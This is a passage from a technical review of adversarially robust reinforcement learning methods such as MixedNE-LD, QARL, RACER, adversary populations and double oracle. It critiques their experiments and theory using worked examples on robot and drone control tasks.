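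Traps in the two-player game cannot explain this result, because this experiment has only one player. It also tests the effect of the noise more cleanly than the main comparison does. With one inner step, both methods update their networks equally often, and apart from the noise, the method differs from the ordinary DDPG baseline only in damping and tuning. Traps may still occur in the two-player runs, but this result makes them unnecessary as an explanation.

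Kamalaruban and colleagues link the robustness to earlier work on wide regions of good parameters. Langevin noise favours such regions because they take up more volume. If a policy still works after its weights change, it may also still work after the robot's mass changes.

At the temperatures used in the experiments, this effect should be small in the long run. Suppose one peak in the return is ten times as wide as another in each of 5,000 parameters. At the highest temperature tested, 0.0001, the wider peak's extra volume makes up for a return that is lower by 0.0001 × 5,000 × ln 10, or about 1.15 points. Good policies for the walking robots earn thousands of points. The noise could still steer training towards wide regions before training settles, but the long-run distribution gives little reason to expect this.

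Exploration is a simpler explanation. The noisy policy also collects the training data, so parameter noise makes the agent try behaviour it otherwise would not. In the 2019 hopper experiments, ordinary DDPG did best with noise on the network's parameters, but the baselines in the newer study had noise only on their actions. On Half-Cheetah with the adversary, the best setting for MixedNE-LD used no action noise, so the agent's own exploration came entirely from its parameters. A baseline with ordinary parameter noise would have tested this explanation directly.

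### A small task with several peaks

An additional experiment used a plain policy-gradient method on an artificial task. The state s is a number between −10 and 10, the action moves it by up to 1, and the reward is

R(s) = sin(√1.7 s) + cos(√0.3 s) + 3.

With probability ρ, a random move replaces the agent's action. Training used ρ = 0.2, and the tests used values from 0 to 0.4. Kamalaruban and colleagues report that MixedNE-LD outperformed both baselines, with and without an adversary.

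This task is hard even for a single agent. The highest reward, about 4.8, is near s = 1, but a separate peak of about 3.7 lies near s = −3.3. To get from the lower peak to the higher one, the agent has to pass through states where the reward falls to about 2.75. Better exploration would help with or without an adversary.

However, the chosen settings suggest that the Langevin noise did not provide it in the two-player version. The best noise level was 0.00001, with an inner-loop setting of 1 and a learning rate of 0.001. If a weight's gradient is around 1, the noise added in each step is about 1/2,200 the size of the gradient step. The method estimates each gradient from a single run through the task, which must introduce errors far larger than this noise.

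With so little noise, MixedNE-LD is close to gradient descent-ascent with slightly smaller steps. The baseline search also included a learning rate of 0.001 but selected 0.0001. Because the two algorithms are nearly identical, part of the reported advantage may be chance variation between sets of five runs.

### Which noise level won

The chosen noise levels in the robot experiments provide another check. The following table gives the best initial level for each task out of 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001:

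| Task | DDPG, α = 0.1 | DDPG, no adversary | TD3, α = 0.1 | TD3, no adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Hopper | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Ant | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Swimmer | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| Reaching arm | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Humanoid | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
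| Inverted pendulum | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

For a weight whose gradient is typically around 1, the noise in an early DDPG step is about 1.4 times as large as the gradient step when the noise level is 0.01, but only about 1/700 as large when the noise level is 0.00001.

If the noise mainly helped the players escape traps in the game, it should be more useful with an adversary than without one. With DDPG, the best noise level was the same in both cases on four tasks, higher without the adversary on three, and higher with it only on the hopper. With TD3, the best level was the same on four tasks, higher with the adversary on three, and lower with it only on the humanoid. The best level also depended on the learning algorithm. On Half-Cheetah, it was a thousand times lower with TD3 than with DDPG, even though the game is the same for both.

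The chosen noise levels therefore do not favour either escape from traps or exploration as the explanation. They may be largely random, because if the return hardly depends on the noise level, small differences between runs determine which level is chosen.

### Uneven tuning

The tuning also gave MixedNE-LD more chances at a good setting than the baselines. For DDPG, Kamalaruban and colleagues tried 24 combinations per task for MixedNE-LD (four levels of Langevin noise with six levels of action noise), but only the six levels of action noise for each baseline. For TD3, they listed 12 settings for MixedNE-LD and 3 for each baseline.

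A larger search tends to raise the best score even when the settings have no effect. Suppose each setting's score is the average of five runs, and every run varies by chance around the same mean. The best of 24 such scores will on average be higher than the best of six by about 0.3 standard deviations of a single run. If single runs have a standard deviation of 1,000 points, the difference is about 300 points.

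Rerunning the chosen settings with new random seeds before comparing the methods would remove this advantage, but they do not say whether they did so. They also do not say whether they judged the settings in the standard environment or under the changed masses and frictions. If they used the changed masses and frictions, they chose the agents partly by the same robustness test that was supposed to evaluate them.

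The two-player comparison is also uneven because the inner loop gives MixedNE-LD about nine times as many critic and policy updates as gradient descent-ascent, even with matched time steps and random seeds. A better critic gives both players better gradients, with or without Langevin noise.

### The reviewers' objections

Two of the four reviewers of the paper by Kamalaruban and colleagues doubted the polynomial examples and objected that the paper lacked a comparison with the Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning of Pinto and colleagues. One also asked for tests with changes in the dynamics that no change of action could reproduce. Another pointed out that exploring the space of network parameters differs from exploring the states of the environment, and that the latter matters more in reinforcement learning.

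The revised paper moves some of the TD3 results into the main text, as two reviewers had asked, but it still has no comparison with the method of Pinto and colleagues. Kamalaruban and colleagues explain that the NR-MDP cannot represent that method's disturbances, because the agent and adversary in an NR-MDP choose from the same set of actions. They add that MixedNE-LD applies to two-player games in general. They could therefore have used Langevin steps in Pinto and colleagues' game, where the adversary pushes on the robot's body, and compared them with the original alternating updates.

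A reviewer also asked for the average improvement over the baselines and later expressed thanks that the request had been addressed, but the revised paper contains no table of average improvements. Another reviewer wanted theoretical results for a more general class of problems, and one still considered the theoretical contribution limited after reading the response.

### Drones with false position readings

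The drone study by Panda and colleagues tests a different kind of robustness. The drone receives the obstacles' positions by radio and its own position from satellite navigation. An attacker who sends false satellite signals changes the drone's estimate of its position without interfering with its controls.

Training had two stages. In the first, the drone learned against an action adversary using the mixed objective and noisy gradient steps. With α between 0.1 and 0.4, stronger adversaries led to lower and more variable rewards. Panda and colleagues continued with the policy for α = 0.1. In the second stage, they altered the drone's observations in the direction that most increased the policy's loss, raising the size of the alterations from 2 to 5 in steps of 0.25.

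At each attack level in the second stage, training also kept the distribution of the critic's temporal-difference errors (the gaps between its estimates and their training targets) close to the distribution from the previous level. This was meant to keep the critic's estimates from drifting as the observations became less reliable.

The first test added a constant error to the drone's satellite position for the whole flight. A mission counted as successful if the drone reached its target within 500 steps, even if it had come too close to an obstacle on the way.

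| Policy | Missions completed under constant false position |
|---|---|
| Adapted in both stages | About 99–100% |
| Ordinary DDPG | Between the other two |
| Best robust baseline | About 20–24% |

The PR-MDP agent appears to be the best robust baseline. Panda and colleagues report that the NR-MDP agent failed almost completely, as did two others, one trained by meta-learning and one designed to resist false observations. Ordinary DDPG thus did better than every robust baseline.

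In a second test, the attacker changed the position error during the flight so that nearby obstacles seemed further away than they were. Most drones still reached the target. The adapted policy earned the highest rewards, and its median number of steps was up to about 22 per cent lower than that of the best robust baseline. The NR-MDP agent had the lowest and most variable rewards.

### What the mixed objective contributed

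None of the baselines in these tests used the mixed objective. The PR-MDP and NR-MDP agents learned with the soft policy iteration of Tessler and colleagues. The adapted policy used the mixed objective only in the first stage of its training, so the gap between 20 and 99 per cent does not measure the objective's value.

In a smaller experiment, Panda and colleagues tested the first-stage policy on its own, with a constant position error of 0.05 units and eight obstacles. Over 100 flights, it averaged more conflicts with obstacles than any of the adapted versions and earned significantly lower rewards. Training with the mixed objective was therefore not enough to protect the drone from false positions, and most of the protection came from the second stage.

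This does not show whether the first stage helped. Testing that would require starting the same second stage from an agent trained without Langevin noise. The paper describes its NR-MDP baseline as the same model without that noise, but the baseline did not go through the second stage.

A simple calculation shows why robustness to altered actions may not carry over to altered observations. Suppose a drone moves along a line towards a target at 0. At position x, it commands a movement of −kx, where k determines how strongly it reacts. With α = 0.1, an adversary that always pushes with an action of 1 holds the drone at a distance of 1/(9k) from the target. The distance is 0.22 for k = 0.5 and 0.11 for k = 1, so training against the adversary favours a stronger reaction.

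If there is no adversary and the position reading is wrong by a constant amount b, the drone moves until the reading is 0, so it stops at a distance b from the target whatever the value of k. If the readings instead have independent random errors, a stronger reaction increases the variance of the drone's position. This variance is k/(2 − k) times the variance of the errors, so it is three times as large for k = 1 as for k = 0.5.

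Measurements by Panda and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. They estimated how fast each critic's value changes when the state changes slightly, and got 6.0 for the action-robust critic and 0.5 for the ordinary DDPG critic. However, a more sensitive critic does not always produce a more sensitive policy.

The difference between action and observation attacks cannot be the whole explanation, because the baseline designed for false observations also failed. That baseline's training may have been too short, and Panda and colleagues give its length as 40 episodes in one place and 100 in another. The way they chose the adapted policy also gave it an advantage. They saved versions at several levels of the second stage and kept the one that avoided obstacles best. The comparison they cite for this choice used false satellite positions, so this type of attack helped select the final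 policy even though it was not used in training.

The 100 flights show how much a given policy's results vary between flights, but not how much results would vary if the policy were retrained from scratch. The paper acknowledges that independently trained policies still need to be tested.

In *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, Panda and Guo (2025) used the mixed objective to train several policies with different values of α, then switched between them during deployment, favouring those that had recently done well. They report shorter paths and more conflict-free flights than with conventional robust methods that do not adapt. Keeping several policies is closer to a mixed strategy than keeping one, but the drone chooses among them using feedback rather than sampling from an equilibrium distribution. The two drone studies share authors and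 the same kind of navigation task, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

### Measurements that would separate the explanations

The MuJoCo results could come from at least three sources: the noise, the longer inner loop, and progress towards an equilibrium. An experimenter could separate the first two by training with all eight combinations of noise or no noise, a short or long inner loop, and an adversary or no adversary. Each combination should have the same number of critic updates and the same number of settings to choose from.

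| Result | Likely source of the gain |
|---|---|
| Noise helps as much without an adversary as with one | Exploration or wide regions of good parameters |
| Long inner loops help even without noise | More policy updates, or a frozen opponent |
| Noise helps only when there is an adversary | Escape from traps in the game |

With five seeds on each of the eight tasks, this would take 320 runs at fixed settings. That number would not be prohibitive, since the original search for α = 0.1 covered 36 settings on eight tasks, which requires at least 288 runs.

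Measuring progress towards an equilibrium requires a separate test. An experimenter would estimate exploitability by training several new adversaries against each frozen agent at the same α, and new agents against each frozen adversary.

To test a mixed strategy, the experimenter would train the new adversary against a collection of saved policies instead of a single one. The noise level would need to stay fixed while those policies were being saved. In the original schedule, the noise falls to about a hundred-billionth of its starting level after 500,000 updates, so policies saved near the end would differ for reasons other than Langevin sampling.

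Another experiment could check whether the gradient baselines get trapped. After a baseline run ends, the experimenter could freeze the adversary, change the agent's weights slightly at random, and continue training the agent alone. The return should rise quickly if the run ended at a non-equilibrium stationary point that is a minimum of the agent's return. At a local saddle point, the agent should drift back or stay at the same return. A control run without the random change would show whether the agent had just not finished learning. The same test with the roles reversed would reveal a stuck adversary, which the agent's high return during training would otherwise hide.

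## Other ways to avoid stalling

Langevin noise changes how the players take their gradient steps, while several other methods change the opponent that the agent trains against. The adversary can start by acting at random and become more purposeful over time, or a group of adversaries can replace a single one. The agent can also keep training against past disturbances, or compute the worst disturbance without training an adversary. Each method avoids some of the traps in the earlier examples, but not all of them.

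### Starting with a random adversary

Against an adversary that acts at random, the agent has an ordinary single-player task, which is comparatively easy to solve, but it learns little about attacks. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023) introduces Quantal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (QARL), an algorithm that starts with a random adversary and moves gradually towards a fully rational one.

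QARL rewards both players for entropy. Unlike the entropy term in the mixed objective, which measures the spread of a distribution over network weights, the one in QARL measures how random a player's action is in each state. An adversary with temperature τ chooses action b in state s with a probability density proportional to

exp(−Q(s, b)/τ),

where Q(s, b) is the agent's expected return after the adversary plays b. At a very high temperature, all actions are about equally likely, and near zero the adversary almost always picks the most harmful one. Game theorists call an equilibrium between players of this kind a quantal response equilibrium.

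Both players learn with soft actor-critic (SAC), which already trains policies of approximately this form. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Draw several temperatures from a probability distribution and train the adversary at each of them, with the agent fixed.
2. Train the agent at the same temperatures, with the adversary fixed.
3. Move the temperature distribution towards zero, but only by a limited amount and only as far as the agent's average return stays above a threshold.

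The target distribution has a mean temperature of 0.001, so the adversary ends up almost fully rational. On a hopping task, the temperature fell while the agent's return was above the threshold of 5 and rose or stayed level when it was below.

The polynomial games show when this can help. In f(θ, ω) = θω − θ²ω², gradient training from (1, 1) leaves the adversary stuck at its worst point. If the adversary instead draws ω uniformly between −2 and 2, the agent's expected payoff is −(4/3)θ², so the agent moves to θ = 0. At that point ω has no effect on the payoff, so the adversary keeps its uniform distribution however low the temperature gets, and the two players are at a mixed equilibrium.

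With the signs reversed, f(θ, ω) = θ²ω² − θω, the same procedure fails for a deterministic agent. Against the random adversary, the agent's expected payoff is (4/3)θ², so an agent that starts at θ = 1 moves to its limit, θ = 2. As the temperature falls, the adversary settles at ω = 0.25, which gives the agent its worst possible payoff, −0.25. The easy task has left the agent stuck at θ = 2, because its gradient doesn't move it away. An agent that chose −2 or 2 with equal probability would avoid this. QARL's agent acts randomly, but it isn't guaranteed to keep both options as training continues.

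### Results against new adversaries

Reddi and colleagues tested QARL on 15 MuJoCo tasks in which the adversary applies strong forces to the robot. After training, they froze each agent and trained a new adversary against it, which the original evaluation of MixedNE-LD did not do. They also varied properties such as mass and friction without an adversary. The table gives the average change in return compared with ordinary SAC. "Alternating training" is the method of Pinto and colleagues, and the two force curricula gradually raise the adversary's strength instead of its rationality.

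| Training method | With a new adversary | With changed physics |
|---|---|---|
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |
| Alternating training | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| Automatic force curriculum | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| MixedNE-LD | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| Hand-designed force curriculum | −18.0% | +11.7% |

MixedNE-LD did better than alternating training when the physics changed but worse against a new adversary. If Langevin steps had brought the players closer to an equilibrium, MixedNE-LD should have done better against the new adversary too. However, the comparison is not a direct replication, because the original experiments used blended actions and mostly DDPG, while these use external forces and SAC.

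The automatic force curriculum uses the same kind of schedule as QARL, so a gradual rise in difficulty cannot be the whole reason for QARL's results. One possible explanation is that a random adversary can still push hard, so the agent meets strong forces from the start, but they don't consistently work against it. A weak adversary doesn't expose the agent to such forces early on.

The benefit of an easy start is clearest when rewards are rare. In one task, the agent must swing up a pole and earns a reward only once the pole is nearly upright. A rational adversary can keep the pole from getting that far, which leaves the agent with no reward to learn from. Reddi and colleagues report that alternating training and MixedNE-LD both did notably badly on this task.

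In another experiment, a four-legged robot had to cross a windy maze. Alternating training produced a policy that failed the task, whereas the robot trained with QARL learned to anchor one leg to the ground and move forward with the others. It still reached the goal when the wind was four times as strong as in training.

The threshold is the method's weak point. If the designer sets it higher than the agent can reach, the adversary stays random and the agent never trains against a real attack. If it is too low, the adversary may become rational before the agent has learned the basics. Returns differ in scale from task to task, so the designer needs some idea of what return is tolerable for each task.

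### A soft adversary in traffic

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) applies a similar idea to self-driving cars. Its adversary chooses the paths of other vehicles. The ideal adversary would give a path y a probability proportional to

prior(y) × exp(−J(y)/τ),

where prior(y) is the path's probability in normal traffic and J(y) is the self-driving car's return when it meets that path. At a high temperature, this adversary produces normal traffic instead of random movements, which is useful because most random paths would be physically absurd.

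In practice, the algorithm generates a limited number of candidate paths and picks one with probability proportional to the exponential term. Suppose the car would earn 10, 12 or 20 points against three candidates. At τ = 1, the algorithm picks the most harmful candidate, which leaves the car with 10 points, 88 per cent of the time and the least harmful almost never. At τ = 10, the probabilities are 46, 37 and 17 per cent.

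The paper's theory covers what it calls the "idealized regularized game". If both players update exactly in such a game, the update is a contraction, meaning that each round reduces the largest error in the estimated state values to at most γ times its previous size. Suppose the estimated value of every state is wrong by at most d. Future rewards are discounted by γ, so the estimated payoff of every pair of actions is wrong by at most γd. The entropy or prior terms do not depend on these estimates, so the new value of each state is also wrong by at most γd.

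This argument requires a separate value for each state and an exact solution of the small game in each one, and the driving algorithm has neither. To save time, it estimates J(y) by comparing the path with recordings of the car's recent drives, without simulating how the car would react to it. The argument also works with a fully rational adversary, so convergence does not depend on softening the adversary. Softening makes the best response unique and ensures that it changes smoothly as the values change.

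### An adversary that holds back

Wu and colleagues build on QARL with an algorithm called RACER, which changes what the adversary wants. Its reward is

r_adversary = −(r_agent + R(s)),

where R(s) measures how close the agent is to failure. For a walking robot, R(s) could grow as the torso drops below a set height. Suppose the robot earns 1 point per step while upright and 0 after a fall, and R(s) is 1.5 after a fall. The adversary then gets −1 per step while the robot is upright and −1.5 after it falls, so it has an incentive to keep the robot on its feet.

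This keeps training away from states where the robot is close to falling and could learn little. However, the game is no longer zero-sum, so its equilibrium may not give the agent the best worst-case return. Because the adversary avoids knocking the robot over, the robot also gets less practice at recovering from such attempts.

RACER also changes how the critics learn. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates, because a single critic tends to be too optimistic. If the critics estimate 100 and 80, the algorithm uses 80, which is 10 below their average. Wu and colleagues argue that attacks make the critics disagree more, and that the estimates then become too low. They add a penalty to the critics' training loss:

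λ (q₁ − q₂)² / (4S),

where q₁ and q₂ are the two estimates and S is their average size. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.)

At the recommended λ of 0.0001, this penalty is probably too small to matter. With estimates of 100 and 80 and a training target of 90, its gradient is almost two million times smaller than that of the ordinary squared error. The results also look more irregular across values of λ than one would expect if the penalty worked as intended. On the walker, the average return was 214 with no penalty, 216 at λ = 0.01, 205 at 0.001, 264 at 0.0001 and 239 at 0.00001.

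Wu and colleagues also trained a new adversary against each frozen agent. The table shows the average return and standard deviation over five random seeds.

| Training method | Walker | Hopper | Cheetah | Balancing a pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating training | 258 ± 50 | 153 ± 112 | 268 ± 52 | 497.8 ± 1.2 |
| MixedNE-LD | 233 ± 42 | 135 ± 215 | 227 ± 54 | 238.0 ± 179.9 |
| QARL | 254 ± 47 | 145 ± 196 | 293 ± 42 | 498.3 ± 0.6 |
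| RACER | 300 ± 47 | 190 ± 191 | 310 ± 27 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

RACER has the highest average on every task, but the differences are small relative to the variation between seeds. Its lead over QARL is about 1.6 standard errors on the walker and less than half a standard error on the hopper.

QARL's advantage over alternating training is also much smaller here than in its own paper, with a clear lead only on the cheetah task. MixedNE-LD again did worse than alternating training, this time on all four tasks. The two studies use closely related tasks and the same base algorithm, so the same factor could have put MixedNE-LD at a disadvantage in both.

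### Training against a population

A single adversary can leave the agent prepared for only one kind of attack. Suppose a robot has to walk east while an adversary blows wind at it from the north or the south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and it may fall over when the wind stops or changes direction. A typical random adversary does not solve this, because it draws a new gust at every step from a single bell curve. If the curve is wide, the gusts largely cancel out, and the robot never learns that a strong wind could blow steadily from either side.

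This example comes from Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, who train the agent against n adversaries. Their objective is

max_θ min_{ω₁, …, ωₙ} (1/n) [J(θ, ω₁) + … + J(θ, ωₙ)].

At the start of each episode, the algorithm randomly picks one adversary to play the whole episode. The agent learns from every episode, while each adversary learns only from the episodes it plays. The adversaries start with different random weights, and the algorithm does nothing else to keep them different.

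The population approximates a mixed strategy using a finite set of adversaries, each with equal probability. Equal probabilities can be a serious restriction when n is small. In the cart task, for example, the adversary's policy is −mx, and at equilibrium it chooses m = −3 with probability 0.37 and m = 3 with probability 0.63.

| Adversaries that the agent trains against | Agent's best gain k | Agent's worst-case cost |
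|---|---|---|
| One at −3, one at 3 | 0.79 | 2.01 |
| Three at −3, five at 3 | 0.73 | 1.92 |
| Exact equilibrium mixture | 0.73 | 1.92 |

Gradient descent-ascent with one adversary gave a worst-case cost of about 2.04, so two adversaries barely improve on it. Eight adversaries are enough, but only if training happens to put three on one side and five on the other. An adversary at −3 would have to pass through less harmful policies to reach 3, so gradient steps will not correct a wrong split.

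Training against a population also cannot make the agent randomise. In the squared-reward game with α = 0.1, suppose half the adversaries play −1 and half play 1. The agent's average reward for action a is 0.81a² + 0.01, which is the same for a = 1, a = −1 and a coin flip between them. Training therefore does not favour the coin flip, although it guarantees an average reward of 0.81 and either fixed action guarantees only 0.64. The method suits games like the cart task, where only the adversary needs a mixed strategy.

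Vinitsky and colleagues ran experiments on a hopper, a four-legged "ant" and a running robot, using a variant of the NR-MDP that adds α times the adversary's action to the agent's without shrinking the agent's own. The way they chose settings avoids some of the problems in the MixedNE-LD experiments. They compared settings on one range of masses and frictions, retrained the chosen setting with ten random seeds, and then tested it on eight further combinations.

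They found that training against a single adversary did not consistently improve robustness, and that new adversaries could easily exploit the resulting agents. Agents trained against a population withstood new adversaries better and were more robust on all three robots. These agents also did about as well as agents trained with random masses and frictions, which is a demanding comparison because the latter had trained on the same range used to choose the settings.

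Adding adversaries does not always help. With a fixed number of episodes, each of ten adversaries gets a tenth of the training a single one would, so Vinitsky and colleagues expected diminishing returns from larger populations.

### Adding best responses one at a time

The double oracle method also uses several policies, but it builds the collection gradually and chooses the probabilities instead of keeping them equal. It starts with one or more policies for each player and repeats three steps:

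1. Play every agent policy against every adversary policy and record the average returns in a table.
2. Compute the mixed equilibrium of this small game by linear programming.
3. Train a best response to the opponent's mixture for each player, and add it to that player's collection.

The method stops when neither new policy does better than the current equilibrium. If each player has finitely many policies, the method always reaches an equilibrium, because at worst it adds every policy.

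In the squared-reward game, it takes three rounds. Suppose the agent starts with action 1 and the adversary with action −1, which is where gradient training gets stuck.

| Round | Agent's actions | Adversary's actions | Equilibrium reward of the small game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | −1 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1, −1 | −1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 1, −1 | −1, 1, 0 | 0.81 |

In round 1, the agent's best response to −1 is the action at the other end of its range. The adversary then adds the action 1, and each player chooses between its two actions with equal probability. The adversary can do slightly better against this agent mixture by playing 0, so it adds 0 in round 3. No further action helps either player, so the method has found the exact equilibrium, including the agent's mixture.

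The jump in round 1 is crucial, and a gradient method that starts from the agent's current action would not find it. With neural networks, each best response therefore has to be trained from a fresh start, and training can still miss the best one. Each added policy requires a full training run, and the table needs new test episodes for each pair of policies. A difficult game may need many additions.

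Players that respond only to the opponent's latest policy, instead of a mixture of policies, can cycle, as in matching pennies. The double oracle method avoids this by keeping earlier policies and giving some probability to those that are still useful.

### Learning from past disturbances

Training can also reuse earlier attacks without keeping several adversaries. Feasibility-Guided Exploration, the method Yu and colleagues (2026) present in *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning*, stores the worst conditions found so far and trains the agent on all of them. Unlike in action-robust training, the adversary picks the conditions of an episode, such as the starting position or the friction of a road, and cannot interfere again until the next episode.

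Let π_t be the agent's policy in round t and c_t the condition that is worst for it. The agent's update is

π_{t+1} = π_t + η × the average gradient of J(π_t, c) over c = c₁, …, c_t.

This is a version of follow the regularised leader. The agent's direction changes slowly because one new condition has little effect on a long average.

To illustrate this, So and colleagues use a game equivalent to matching pennies, in which π and c lie between −1 and 1 and the agent's payoff is πc. Under gradient descent-ascent, the latest pair of strategies keeps circling the equilibrium at (0, 0), and only the average over all rounds approaches it. With So and colleagues' update, the average also converges, and in their plot the latest policy does too. With η = 0.1 and a start at π = 0.95, π overshoots to −0.39, returns to 0.28 and continues in shrinking swings.

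The proof concerns averages. Since c_t is the worst condition for π_t, the agent would have done at least as well in round t under any other condition c. Let R be the agent's regret after T rounds, which is how much more it could have earned in total by using the best single policy throughout. Then, for any policy π and condition c,

average of J(π_t, c) ≥ average of J(π_t, c_t) ≥ average of J(π, c_t) − R/T.

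Suppose the agent draws one of its T past policies at random, and the adversary draws one of the T past conditions. The inequality shows that the exploitability of this mixed pair is at most R/T. If regret grows like √T, running a hundred times as many rounds reduces this bound to a tenth of its value.

So and colleagues prove that regret grows this slowly if the payoff is concave in the agent's policy. They also assume that the payoff is convex in the condition, which lets them replace the mixture with a single average policy and a single average condition. They acknowledge that neither assumption holds for neural networks.

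Without concavity, gradient updates can stall, as in the polynomial game θ²ω² − θω. If the agent starts at θ = 1, the adversary's best response is ω = 0.5, where the agent's gradient is zero. The agent does not move, so the adversary gives the same response again, and the memory fills with copies of ω = 0.5. A search over all policies would find θ = −2, which earns 2 against that response, but a gradient update cannot.

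### Finding the conditions worth practising

In real tasks, some conditions make failure unavoidable. A car that starts at high speed on sheer ice will crash whatever it does, and an unrestricted adversary would choose that condition every time. To prevent this, So and colleagues train a classifier to estimate which conditions are survivable. In their simulators, the same actions always have the same effects, so one safe run proves that a condition is survivable, but a crash doesn't prove that it isn't, because a better policy might have avoided the crash.

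The agent spends 88 per cent of its training episodes on conditions that the classifier does not yet label survivable. Another 10 per cent come from the memory of worst conditions, and the remaining 2 per cent from the original distribution. The tasks include driving past other cars, keeping two aircraft in formation and stopping a hopping robot from falling through a gap between two platforms. On difficult conditions, the method covered over 50 per cent more than the best existing method.

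Most of this gain seems to come from exploration. When So and colleagues switched off the exploration episodes in the driving task, the agent mastered far fewer difficult conditions. Removing the memory had a smaller effect on the difficult conditions, but it made the agent fail on more of the easy ones and made training on a toy task unstable. The memory therefore helps to prevent forgetting, as one would expect from averaging over past opponents, but the 50 per cent figure does not measure its value.

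A version of alternating training in which the adversary chose one condition per episode had the second-largest gain on difficult conditions in three of five tasks. It also got worse on more easy conditions than any other method. Training only against the latest attack can apparently make an agent forget how to handle ordinary situations.

### Computing the worst action directly

The last approach removes the adversary network. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* trains a second critic, Q_adv, that estimates the agent's return under the worst possible attack. For a deterministic policy μ, its training target is

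r + γ min_δ Q_adv(s′, μ(s′) + δ),

where no component of the disturbance δ may exceed ε in size. The algorithm searches for the worst δ by following the critic's gradient downwards. The target includes the worst disturbance at the next step, and Q_adv already includes those at later steps, so the critic accounts for attacks planned over the whole episode.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of its normal return and its worst-case return. When the gradients of these two returns conflict, the algorithm removes from each the part that opposes the other. The paper proves that, with exact calculations and no weight on the normal return, alternating between evaluating and improving the policy leads to the policy with the highest worst-case return. It also reports better robustness to several kinds of action attack in simulated control tasks, without a loss of normal performance.

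*Accelerating Action-Robust Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient via Parallel Optimization* (Kim and Shibuya, 2026) does the same for the NR-MDP with an even simpler search. If each of N motors accepts commands between −1 and 1, the adversary's possible actions form a hypercube with 2^N corners. The algorithm evaluates the critic at every corner in parallel and picks the one with the lowest value.

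The paper argues that a small α lets the adversary move the executed action only slightly, so a simple local approximation of Q is enough. If Q is roughly linear over that small range, its minimum is at a corner. If the agent's action is at a peak of Q, then Q curves downwards in every direction, and the minimum is again at a corner. The paper calls this case convex, but the argument requires Q to be concave, since a convex function can have its minimum in the middle.

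The approximation can fail when α is large. For example, suppose the reward is the absolute value of the executed action and α is one half. If the agent plays 0.5, the adversary can reduce the reward to 0 by playing −0.5. The corners −1 and 1 give rewards of 0.25 and 0.75, so searching only the corners would overestimate the agent's worst-case reward.

Kim and Shibuya tested the method on the hopping robot with α = 0.1, varying the robot's mass between 0.1 and 2.1 times its normal value. The method was about as robust as NR-MDP training with one adversary update per agent update, and took 3.69 seconds per 1,000 steps instead of 6.54. NR-MDP training with ten agent updates per adversary update was just as fast, at 3.67 seconds. The search covers only eight corners for the hopper, which has three motors, but would have to cover 131,072 for the standard simulated humanoid, which has 17.

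### Can a deterministic agent reach the optimum?

Replacing the adversary with a search removes one cause of stalling. In the game θω − θ²ω², gradient training can leave the adversary stuck at its worst point, but a search over all its options would find a better one. The agent's worst-case payoff is then −2|θ| − 4θ², and improving it leads the agent straight to the equilibrium at θ = 0. In the sign-reversed game, the agent can still stall even with a perfect search, because its worst-case payoff is flat over most of its range and small changes do not improve it.

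Even perfect training does not always get a deterministic agent to the NR-MDP optimum. The search finds the best attack on an action that the adversary already knows, so the agent solves

max_a min_b Q(s, (1 − α)a + αb).

In the squared-reward game with α = 0.1, the deterministic solution is a = 1 or a = −1, with a guaranteed reward of 0.64. The optimum is 0.81, which only a random policy reaches. Kim and Shibuya compare their agent only with other deterministic agents, so their experiment could not reveal this loss. In a one-step game, there is no loss if Q is concave in the action, because playing the average of a random policy's actions then does at least as well as the random policy.

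The adversary-aware method also has a version for stochastic policies, but it does not take full advantage of randomization. Suppose the reward is again the square of the executed action, the agent chooses an action between −1 and 1, and the adversary adds a perturbation δ between −0.1 and 0.1. A fixed action of 1 guarantees a reward of at least 0.81. Choosing −1 or 1 by a fair coin flip guarantees an expected reward of at least 1 if the adversary must choose δ before the coin lands.

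The paper's theory is correct here, because it averages over the agent's actions before finding the worst δ. But the practical policy update finds a separate δ for each action the agent draws. Both outcomes of the coin flip then appear to earn 0.81, so the agent has no reason to prefer the coin flip to a fixed action.

### Costs and outputs

The methods also differ in their computing costs and in whether they can produce a mixed strategy.

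| Method | What it changes | Extra cost | Can it output a mixed strategy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random adversary that becomes rational | The adversary's temperature | Training at several temperatures, and test runs to adjust the schedule | Partly: the agent draws a new action at each step, from the distributions its network can represent |
| Population of adversaries | The number of opponents | One network per adversary, each with a share of the episodes | For the adversary, with equal probabilities |
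| Double oracle | The set of policies and their probabilities | A full training run for each new policy, and tests of every pair | Yes, for both players |
| Memory of past disturbances | The conditions that the agent practises on | A search for the worst condition in each round, plus classifiers in the version for robots | Yes, if the designer saves past policies and draws one at random |
| Direct search for the worst action | The adversary network, which it removes | A search at each update, over up to 2^N corners in the NR-MDP version | Not with a deterministic agent |
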